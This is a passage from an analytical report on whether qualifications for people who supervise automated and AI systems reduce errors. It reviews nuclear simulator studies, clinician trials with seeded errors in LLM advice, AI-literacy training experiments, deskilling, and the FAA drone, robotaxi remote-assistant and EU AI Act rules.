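All seven crews with the wrong display missed the five-minute limit, and all seven with the correct display met it. If the display had made no difference, chance would produce a split this complete only about once in 1,700 times. The limit was harsh, since clearer signs of a leak appeared later. Still, every operator in both groups held a licence, and the outcome depended on the display. An examiner could add false readings to the simulator test, but a more reliable valve sensor would help every crew, much like the device that stops a crane's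 ball from hitting the boom.

### Success for the wrong reason

The harder loss-of-water scenario also shows how difficult it is to score an operator. The procedure told crews to start bleed and feed when the levels in two steam generators fell below 12 percent. Two gauges were stuck above 12 percent, so the readings would never meet this condition, and crews had to notice that the readings had stopped falling when they should have kept falling.

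Only one of the three successful crews worked this out. The other two started in time because they had caused the reactor pressure to rise past a different trigger. One had switched on emergency pumps while unsure which procedure to follow, and the other had failed to lower the pressure in the steam generators as instructed.

A former shift supervisor rated each crew's work from 1 to 5. The supervisor gave a 1 to the crew that had correctly diagnosed the fault, because it then waited too long to act, and a 4 to the crew that had switched on the pumps, because doing so increased the safety margin. An examiner who looked only at timing would have passed all three crews, so a regulator would have to check which kind of score predicts accidents before using simulator scores as a proxy for safety.

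Differences in experience did not explain which crews acted in time. Every crew had some experienced members, though, so the study cannot show how a crew of beginners would have done. Teamwork seemed to matter more. In one crew that acted late, the operators suspected that the gauges were wrong, but the supervisor disagreed. In other late crews, the supervisor lost track of the overall situation. The NRC licenses individuals, and a crew whose members are all licensed can still work badly together.

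The spread between crews does not show that a stricter exam would help, because screening only works on lasting differences. Each crew tried each version once, so a poor result could reflect a weak crew or a bad day. To find out how much of the spread lasts, researchers would have to test the same crews repeatedly on different emergencies of similar difficulty.

### Estimating the benefit with a risk model

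With few accidents to study, a regulator might try to calculate the effect of better operators. Plant risk models already include estimates of human error, so an analyst could lower those error rates and see how much the calculated risk of core damage falls.

The Halden results are a reason to distrust the answer. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often crews would fail at each task without seeing the crews' results, and their estimates for the same task differed widely. Some were much too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Many analysts had assumed that detailed emergency procedures would make crews act in roughly the same way, but the crews often had to use their own judgement, and their actions varied. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) later compared predictions with the performance of crews at an American plant, again using a simulator.

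### Comparisons that might become possible

The NRC could check whether plants whose operators score higher, or fail requalification less often, have fewer serious events. Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, because a well-managed plant may both train its operators and maintain its generators better. Plants also write many of their own exam questions, so scores may not be comparable between plants.

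"Generally licensed" operators, a new kind of reactor operator, do not provide a clean unlicensed comparison group. The NRC's optional rules for new reactors, known as Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that some of these reactors can use generally licensed operators, which reduces the need for site-specific licensing. These reactors do not depend on people for their core safety functions, so if such a plant has few accidents, the design may be the reason. The operators will also be tested, since NRC guidance covers examination programmes for them.

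Changes at existing plants could be more informative. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a rule that would allow more flexibility in licensing control-room staff and would cover plants already running. If some plants relaxed their requirements years before others, researchers could test crews from both groups on the same simulated emergencies before and after the change. The first tests would have to take place before the rule takes effect.

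## Clinicians who use AI: trials of trained users

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still made worse diagnoses when ChatGPT's advice contained mistakes. So the course did not eliminate automation bias, though it may have reduced it. The trial can't show whether it did, because every physician had taken the course. No published trial appears to have randomised AI training among clinicians. The closest experiments tested students and office workers, with conflicting results.

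### Planted mistakes in the Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial by researchers based mainly in Lahore. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The trial used seeded errors, which are deliberate mistakes placed in an AI system's output to see whether people catch them. A randomly chosen half of the physicians saw the recommendations unchanged, and the other half saw seeded errors in three of the six.

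The course had covered what such models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically, so the physicians had studied roughly the skill that the trial tested.

Reviewers scored each case without knowing which group the physician belonged to. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration in the AEA RCT Registry, lists points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final choice and sensible next steps. Physicians who saw the unchanged advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those who saw the flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

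That figure probably understates the harm from the errors, because it includes three cases where both groups saw the same correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points becomes about 23 points on the flawed cases. The effect was presumably larger still among physicians who read the advice, since only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

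### What access to the model added

A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, instead trained all 60 of its physicians and then randomized only their access to the model. Among the 58 who finished, those with access scored 71.4 percent and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

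The model, again GPT-4o, scored 11.5 points higher on its own than the physicians who were using it, so on average they would have done better to copy its answers. But LUMS, the Lahore university behind the trial, reports that physicians beat the model in 31 percent of cases. These involved warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed. A useful certificate would identify people who can recognize such cases.

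### Why neither trial measures the training

Both trials trained all their participants, so neither measures the effect of training. One randomised whether the advice contained errors, and the other randomised access to the model. In the Lahore trial, trained physicians lost 14 points to the seeded errors, but the result doesn't show how many points untrained physicians would have lost. If they would have lost 25, the course prevented 11 points of harm. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost only five, it made matters worse, perhaps by teaching physicians to rely on ChatGPT.

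Qazi, who led the trial, credited the 27.5 points to AI literacy training in the talk announcement *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, although both groups had the training. The announcement also called the comparison group in the seeded-error trial "unassisted", but that group had ChatGPT too.

Comparing the companion trial with one elsewhere does not solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through similar written cases. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference, with median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without. The physicians in Pakistan gained much more, but their 20-hour course may not be the reason. They scored only 42.6 percent without the model, so they had far more room to improve, and they used a newer model.

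To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to take it or not, then give both groups a mix of correct and incorrect AI advice.

### Experiments that randomised the training

The largest such experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. About half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong unless the consultant spotted crucial details in interview notes.

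Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5 percent got the right answer. The figure was 70.6 percent for those who used GPT-4, and 60 percent for those who also got videos and documents on how to use it well.

The training may have done harm, but the evidence for that is weak. If it made no difference, chance would produce a gap of 10.6 points or more between the two GPT-4 groups about 8 percent of the time. The training helped a little on other tasks that GPT-4 handled well, raising the average grade from 5.68 to 5.86 out of 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.38 on those tasks.

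On the brand task, the trained group's recommendations also received the highest ratings for coherence, even though more of them were wrong. The materials taught people to get good output from GPT-4, which is a different skill from noticing bad output. A certificate in prompt writing could have the same weakness.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured how often students accepted wrong AI answers and how often they rejected correct ones. They gave 36 Estonian high-school students maths puzzles along with GPT-4o's answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, a randomly chosen half of the students read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The others read only a brief introduction.

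| What the students read | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction (17 students) | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Text on limits and proper use (19 students) | 48.7% | 36.8% |

The text made students reject correct advice significantly more often (p = 0.025). Its effect on how often they accepted wrong advice is unclear, as the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. The researchers also excluded five students for rushing through the training text. The control group was not screened this way, so the exclusions partly undo the randomisation, as counting only licensed drivers did in DeKalb County.

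Students who rejected a correct answer from ChatGPT could not get the puzzle right, because the researchers had removed that answer from the remaining options. At the rates in the table, the text would do more good than harm only if ChatGPT were wrong more than 70 percent of the time.

Two earlier experiments were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite Chiang and Yin (2021), who found that a short warning about an AI system's lower accuracy on unfamiliar data made people accept less wrong advice. In Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. Both experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may trust a fluent chatbot more.

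### Practice in spotting failures

A longer course with practice may work better than a text. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop in a French middle school, where pupils discussed faulty chatbot answers and practised correcting them. Two days later, they and pupils from other classes solved science problems, mostly with GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out something important.

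Pupils from the workshop used 51.5 percent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 percent for other pupils. They used 74.4 percent of the good prompts, nearly as many as the others (79.2 percent). They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question after using a poor prompt. The pupils became choosier without rejecting everything, which is what a good course should achieve.

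However, the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been weaker or less interested. Two days is also a short time to remember a lesson.

Experiencing a system's failures during training seems to reduce some errors but not others. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated alarm and fault-finding system. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while others were only told that this could happen. Those who had seen it miss faults overlooked fewer problems when it gave no alert (omission errors), but acted on its wrong advice just as often (commission errors).

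That result may reflect what they practised, since the system's failures in training were missed faults. An examiner who wants candidates to resist wrong diagnoses should probably have them practise on wrong diagnoses. A review of older research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But training could still reduce the bias, and that might be worthwhile.

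### Why an exam has to count both kinds of mistake

A candidate who rejected everything the AI suggested would get full marks on an exam that counted only how often candidates accepted wrong advice. But general distrust is not much use in practice. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports experiments in which people classified images with the help of unreliable AI advice. Urging them to be sceptical tended to make their performance worse.

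Overall accuracy can mislead in the other direction, rising while people get worse at catching the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Some also saw more detail about how the AI had reached it. The extra detail raised the share of right advice that people followed from 67.8 to 77.4 percent, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 43.8 to 35.4 percent. The overall share of good decisions still rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent.

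The improvement came entirely from the mix of cases. If users had behaved the same way with an AI that was right only 40 percent of the time, the extra detail would have made their decisions slightly worse. An examiner should therefore report the two rates separately, so that a regulator can work out what they imply for the system the operator will supervise.

### Warnings at the moment of decision

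A hospital could warn physicians when they are about to use doubtful advice, instead of relying on what they remember from a course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians had AI training, at least 10 hours according to the registration listed by DecenTrialz. Each faced six cases, three with seeded errors.

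A random half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light beside each recommendation. The ratings were averaged across three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is good evidence that such warnings can help people who already have training. It does not show that warnings work better than training, and the overall score does not separate catching errors from accepting good advice. The earlier Lahore trial used a different model and different physicians, so we cannot say that the warnings recovered half of the 14 points lost there.

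The warnings also gave physicians a second opinion from three other models, in addition to reminding them to be careful. This second opinion may be especially good at catching errors that researchers insert, because the other models are unlikely to make the same ones. If all the models make the same error, the light could be green when the advice is wrong.

Another option is to change the order of work. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of 70 clinicians in which the clinician and a customised version of GPT assessed each case separately, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent for clinicians using traditional resources. The comparison group had no AI, though, so the gain may come from the model rather than from the way of working.

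### Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it

Training in the job itself may protect people better than a course about AI. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
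|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists got the case right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got most of these cases wrong. When the suggestion was right, accuracy differed by less than three points across the three experience groups. An exam in which the AI was always right would therefore hardly have distinguished the experts from the beginners.

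The researchers made up the suggestions instead of taking them from a real model. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at work.

A missing alert can mislead experienced people too. Sánchez reports on another study, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service looked at scans with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39 percent with AI and 71 percent without it.

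Experience made an even clearer difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), a simulation in which twenty radiology residents read written breast-imaging cases with cancer risk estimates from ChatGPT-4 Turbo. When the researchers made the estimates wrong, junior residents' share of correct management decisions fell from 77.3 to 45.3 percent, while senior residents' share fell only from 90.7 to 89.3 percent. But each group had only ten residents, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, which may have made them easy for a senior resident to spot.

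Experience only helps if it brings skill at the task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well, with advice from GPT-4. The tutors accepted about 70 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 80 percent for the lay people, but they also overrode more of the right advice and were slightly less accurate overall. Without AI, they had been no better at the task than the lay people. Their training seems to have made them more confident in disagreeing with GPT-4 without teaching them when to do so.

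### Losing the skill after the exam

Routine use of AI could gradually weaken clinicians' ability to resist its errors, if that ability depends on being able to do the task unaided. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. It covered only procedures done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using it routinely.

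The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before the software was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so loss of skill is only one possible explanation. The patients may have changed, particularly if doctors began to use the software for those most likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have kept their skill but made less effort without the software. Researchers could test for loss of skill by showing the same recorded procedures to doctors who use the software and doctors who do not, and repeating the test over time.

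*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports some similar evidence from outside medicine. Over four weeks, people judged news items with a chatbot's help. They judged them much more accurately with its help, but their accuracy without it declined. Tiredness within each session may explain part of the decline.

If certification had required endoscopists to find adenomas in at least 25 percent of unaided procedures, the Polish doctors as a group would have passed before the software arrived and failed a few months later, while still certified. Even retesting every ten years, an option for American internists, would be far too infrequent to catch such a rapid decline in time.

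More frequent testing would help, but one doctor's results from ordinary work are too noisy to serve as a test. An examiner would need about 800 of the doctor's unaided procedures from before the change, and 800 from after it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Testing doctors on a standard set of recorded cases would be more practical. Sánchez suggests auditing how well clinicians work without AI, but notes that nobody has yet shown that such audits improve safety.

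Whether unaided skill is worth testing depends on the job. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. A doctor who always has the software might therefore find more adenomas than before, even after losing some skill. The lost skill matters when the software is unavailable or wrong, and a certificate for people expected to catch its errors should cover both situations.

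### What stronger models may change

Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. According to OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*, an April 2026 study in *Science* found that a language model outperformed physicians on a wide range of reasoning tasks, including emergency-room decisions.

Better models should make wrong advice rarer. In the Lahore trial, the errors lowered scores by roughly 23 points per flawed case, assuming the groups did equally well on the other cases. If a model made a serious error in one case in 20 instead of one in two, and each error did the same damage, the average loss would be about one point. But physicians who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for them, so each one could do more damage. The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. A trial in which half of the advice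 is wrong cannot show how much damage rarer errors would do.

As models improve, rejecting correct advice will cause more errors than accepting wrong advice. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), people followed GPT-4o in about 70 percent of the cases where they disagreed with it. The researchers calculated that following it in 92 percent of those cases would have raised accuracy from 85.1 to 87.7 percent, close to the 88.4 percent that GPT-4o achieved alone. If a model is right 95 percent of the time, its users will have 19 chances to reject good advice for every chance to catch an error. A course that makes them even slightly too suspicious could cause more errors than it prevents.

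## Rules for people who supervise driverless cars, drones and other AI systems

Companies already employ people to supervise driverless cars, delivery drones and other AI systems, so regulators have had to choose rules without a trial to guide them. Regulators have mostly let the companies decide who is competent. The FAA proposes to drop the individual pilot certificate for long-distance drone flights. No US federal standard covers the people who advise driverless cars remotely, and the European Union weakened its AI training requirement in July 2026.

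### Long-distance drones without certified pilots

In the United States, someone who flies a small drone for work normally needs a remote pilot certificate and has to keep the drone in sight. The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on August 7, 2025, would allow routine flights out of the operator's sight for parcel delivery, crop spraying and other uses. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, and nobody involved would need a pilot certificate.

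DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, quotes at length the FAA's proposal, under which each company would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for all its flights. This person could qualify through training, experience or expertise, and the company would judge whether that was enough. Flight coordinators would watch the aircraft and, according to the FAA's summary, intervene if necessary. A coordinator would need at least five hours of supervised experience with the same make and model in the past 12 months. If the manufacturer's approved instructions did not call for a coordinator, the drone could fly with nobody watching it.

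In an ordinary plane, the pilot controls the flight and is responsible for its safety. The FAA argues that automated drones rely on technology for this, so the pilot's role has shrunk and will keep shrinking. It would therefore move some responsibilities from individuals to organisations, which it calls a "corporate responsibility model". Coordinators could not fly the drone by hand, because the rule would ban joysticks and allow only simple commands, such as a change of altitude or heading.

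The agency also says that people who fly small drones under the existing rules, known as Part 107, should still take a test because they fly by hand and many are hobbyists or individuals who may not know the regulations. Their certificate requires a knowledge test, mostly on regulations, but no test of flying skill.

The FAA is right that a hand-flying test would be pointless for coordinators, who cannot fly by hand. But they still have to notice when something is wrong and choose the right command, and Bainbridge argued, writing about control rooms, that this kind of work needs more skill as automation improves. The FAA's reasoning is a good argument against requiring the old certificate, but not against a test designed for the new job.

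Five hours on the same model addresses one weakness of the crane certificates, which did not always prepare operators for unfamiliar controls, but it may not prepare anyone for a failure. If a drone needed human help once in every 500 flight hours, a coordinator who watched one drone for five hours would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it happen. Unless the company added simulated failures, nearly all new coordinators would start work having seen only normal flights.

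The proposal also limits work to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, and requires 10 hours of rest before a shift. These limits should reduce fatigue, but they do little to keep attention from fading during a shift. A coordinator could watch several drones at once if the manufacturer allowed it.

### Objections to the drone proposal

The proposal drew more than a million comments, according to Flying. In one of the more specific objections, Pilot Institute, a company that trains pilots, compared flight coordinators with aircraft dispatchers, who help plan and follow flights from the ground (DroneXL, 2025). Dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training at approved facilities, but coordinators would need nothing comparable. Pilot Institute warned that companies could give coordinators only minimal courses, and recommended that they hold the existing remote pilot certificate plus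 a new rating for autonomous flights beyond sight.

The comparison shows that the FAA would treat two similar jobs differently, but not which treatment is safer. The existence of a dispatcher's certificate is not evidence that it prevents accidents. Requiring the existing remote pilot certificate would add little beyond knowledge of the regulations. The new rating could be more useful if candidates had to handle failures to earn it. Pilot Institute would probably gain customers from either requirement.

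TTD, which represents transport unions, also objected that the proposal favours the drone industry by setting lower standards for managers, aircraft and pilots than traditional commercial aviation does. The standards are lower for pilot certification, but a delivery drone carries no passengers, so the main danger is to people on the ground and in other aircraft. The right standard therefore depends on how often the drones crash and where.

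Industry groups and many drone companies had the opposite objection. They disliked the ban on manual control, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). If the FAA allowed manual control, its argument against certificates would be weaker, because coordinators would then have a flying skill to test.

Congress gave the FAA until December 7, 2026 to issue the final rule, and a White House office has been reviewing the text since July 10 (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). The agency missed the deadline, and the review was still going on the next day (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). The final version could still add a certificate. However, when the agency reopened comments in January, it asked only about right of way and the devices that make aircraft visible to each other, which is weak evidence that it was not reconsidering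 the staffing rules.

### What remote assistants do, and how often

When a driverless car meets a scene that its software cannot handle, such as a blocked lane or confusing roadworks, it can send a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the situation and answers a question or suggests what to do. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) about these workers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, sets out their answers.

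All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants help the cars. This is the most serious gap in the evidence on whether qualifications matter, because nobody can calculate the assistants' error rate without knowing how many requests they handle.

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported having about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for about 43 cars. The cars drove more than four million miles a week and gave over 400,000 rides.

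These numbers don't show how often requests occur. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 700,000 minutes a week. If each request took one minute and the assistants never paused, they could handle nearly two requests per ride. If requests filled only 5 percent of their time, they would handle about one for every 11 rides. Critics and supporters could use these figures to argue opposite views on whether the cars depend on people, and nobody outside the company can tell who is closer to the truth.

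Waymo mainly replies to its critics that its assistants advise the cars and do not drive them. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously, and the driving software can reject their suggestions. Waymo also dismisses the comparison with aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. This reasonably describes how an assistant's job differs from a drone coordinator's. Someone who answers questions as they arrive should find it easier to stay attentive than someone who waits for a rare fault.

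The job differs between companies, however. Tesla's assistants can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. If a regulator wrote one test for all "remote assistants", it would test some people on a task they never do.

### Whether an assistant needs a US driving licence

About half of Waymo's assistants work outside the United States, and Waymo requires them to hold a local driving licence instead of an American one. The company told a Senate hearing that it had assistants in the Philippines. Markey's office found no other company with a similar policy, although Motional employs a few people who could not get a licence because of a physical disability.

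Markey's office argues that a US licence guarantees a minimum standard of competence and that a foreign licence is no substitute because road rules differ between countries. Road rules do differ, but much of a driving test covers steering, braking and parking, which most remote assistants never do. Motional employs disabled staff, for example, and someone who cannot turn a wheel may still be good at judging traffic at a junction. A written test on the traffic law of the cities where the cars run would address Markey's concern more directly than a licence from any one state.

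The studies of ordinary drivers don't show whether certifying the operators of AI systems reduces accidents either, because they did not isolate the effect of the driving test and they all covered people who drove the vehicle themselves.

Waymo also screens its assistants by reviewing their driving history, running criminal background checks and drug tests, and assessing their colour vision and spatial recognition. A separate team, based entirely in the United States, deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. Waymo describes this team as "certified" for more complex tasks, but Waymo made that judgement itself, so outsiders cannot know how hard the standard is to meet.

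Waymo could compare the error rates of its American and overseas assistants, but any difference could be due to signal delay or the mix of work rather than the licence. The typical one-way delay between car and assistant is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 miles per hour travels more than four feet in that extra tenth of a second. The two groups may also receive different requests, and the American group includes the emergency team.

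Delays also vary between companies. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds, while Motional reported 300 from the car to the assistant and 80 in the other direction. May Mobility's average was 100 to 140, but its worst case was 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for giving advice.

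### The school bus

In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board published its findings so far on a Waymo car that had passed a school bus while students were boarding. According to Markey's office's summary of the investigation, the bus had its stop sign extended, but an assistant gave the car incorrect information, and the car relied on it and drove past. Passing a bus in that situation is illegal.

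All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This case contradicts that assurance and weakens Waymo's argument that advice is harmless because the car can reject it. It also reverses the usual worry about automation bias, because the software followed a person's mistaken advice.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US licence, but the answer would not show whether the licence mattered. The assistant may not have known the rule about school buses, which American learner drivers study, or may have known it but misread the picture or seen one that was out of date. A licence exam addresses only ignorance of the rule. Licensed Americans also drive past stopped school buses, so knowing the rule does not guarantee that a driver will obey it.

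Knowing whether the assistant held a foreign or an American licence would not show whether the type of licence affects how often assistants make mistakes. If Waymo's two groups handled equally many requests and were equally good, any single mistake would have a 50 percent chance of coming from the foreign-licensed group. To compare the groups, investigators would need to know how many school bus requests each had answered and how many it had got wrong.

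The case is better evidence about the system's design. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that would let a car pass a school bus, or program the car to stay put whenever its sensors detect an extended stop sign. Either change would protect against a mistake, whatever its cause.

### The Tempe crash

In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel with full control of the brakes and steering and, unlike a remote operator, faced no network delay. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The driver was looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

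The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one.

A knowledge test would have helped little, because safety drivers already know they should watch the road. A certifying body that could suspend operators might have helped if it had received reports of phone use before the crash. But Uber was in a better position to act, since it could have checked recordings from inside its cars or kept the second crew member.

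The safety driver in Tempe had to notice danger without any prompt, while Waymo's assistant only had to respond correctly to a request. Putting a person in the car, as the Minneapolis ordinance would, removes the network delay but brings back the problem of staying attentive. An exam that drills people on unusual scenes could plausibly reduce mistakes like the assistant's. Shorter shifts and monitoring by the company are probably more promising for safety drivers.

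### The European Union's competence requirement

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and lawmakers amended it in July 2026. Under the Act, the maker of an AI system is a "provider" and the organisation that uses it is a "deployer". The relevant articles are Article 4, which covers AI systems in general, and Articles 14 and 26, which cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides which emergency patients need care first.

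| Provision | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 27, 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 26 | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | The same dates as Article 14 |

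The amendments delay the deadlines by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also gives 2027 and 2028 as the new deadlines. Until then, a company that assigns an unqualified person to watch a high-risk system does not breach Article 26.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the duty in Article 4 of the AI Act. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to support its development. The new text adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". This is far from a certification requirement, which would involve checking that each individual had reached a specific level.

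According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened small ones. That is a sensible objection to testing everyone, because Article 4 covers an office worker who drafts letters with a chatbot as well as an engineer who relies on AI to run a factory. But lawmakers did not estimate how much harm better-trained staff might prevent.

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Article 26 comes closest in the Act to a rule about operators, but it does not define "necessary competence" or specify an exam. One hospital could therefore accept an hour-long video as sufficient training, while another tests whether its staff can spot deliberately planted errors.

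Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. The provider must deliver the system in a way that lets overseers stay aware of this bias, understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop the system. Awareness may not be enough, since even the trained physicians in the Lahore trial did worse when the advice was wrong.

These duties mostly do not cover the supervisors of robotaxis and drones. Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to AI in products under a separate list of EU laws, which includes those on motor vehicles and civil aviation. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for these products to each industry's rules. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, so a requirement like Article 14 may apply to drones later.

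The amendments also allow the Commission to limit Article 14 for some other products if existing safety law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify which ones. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 this way, so deployers of those products would still have to choose competent people.

### An "AI driver's licence"

An "AI driver's licence" would go much further than Article 4 by requiring ordinary users to pass a test before using AI, or at least before using it at work. The European Computer Driving Licence, a voluntary precedent, has certified people in basic computer skills since the 1990s. Some training companies now sell AI courses under similar names, but their certificates have no legal force.

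One driving test can cover most of what drivers need because they all do roughly the same task with roughly the same machine. The analogy with driving appeals to people because a careless AI user can also hurt others, but a nurse checking drug doses and a lawyer checking citations need to spot quite different mistakes, even with the same chatbot. A general test would probably end up covering how such models work and how to write prompts. The consultants who received that kind of training did no better at resisting GPT-4's wrong advice, and may have done worse.

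Narrower licences are easier to defend because an examiner can list the failures that matter and test for them. The NRC licenses reactor operators for a particular plant, and Pilot Institute's proposed drone rating would cover a particular kind of flight. But people with narrower licences need a new test when they change systems, and perhaps after a major software update.

### What the records can show

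None of these arrangements produces public data linking a supervisor's qualifications to accidents. The table lists what companies and regulators collect, or would collect under the proposed drone rule.

| Supervisors of | Accidents | Exposure | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance drones (proposed rule) | Deaths and serious injuries go to federal investigators, who publish their findings | Companies would keep records of each flight | Companies would judge their own staff, with no national exam results |
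| Driverless cars in the United States | NHTSA has collected and published crash reports since 2021 | Waymo publishes miles driven, but none of the seven companies disclosed how often assistants help | Companies told Markey their general policies |
| High-risk AI systems in the EU | Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, with no general duty to publish them | Deployers must keep system logs for at least six months | The Act sets up no register of overseers |

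The drone records could become the most useful because companies would have to keep detailed records of every flight, according to the law firm Crowell. If those records named the coordinator on duty, the FAA could compare accidents per flight hour among coordinators with different training. It would also have to obtain the training records, and the companies' courses might differ too much to treat all trained coordinators as one group.

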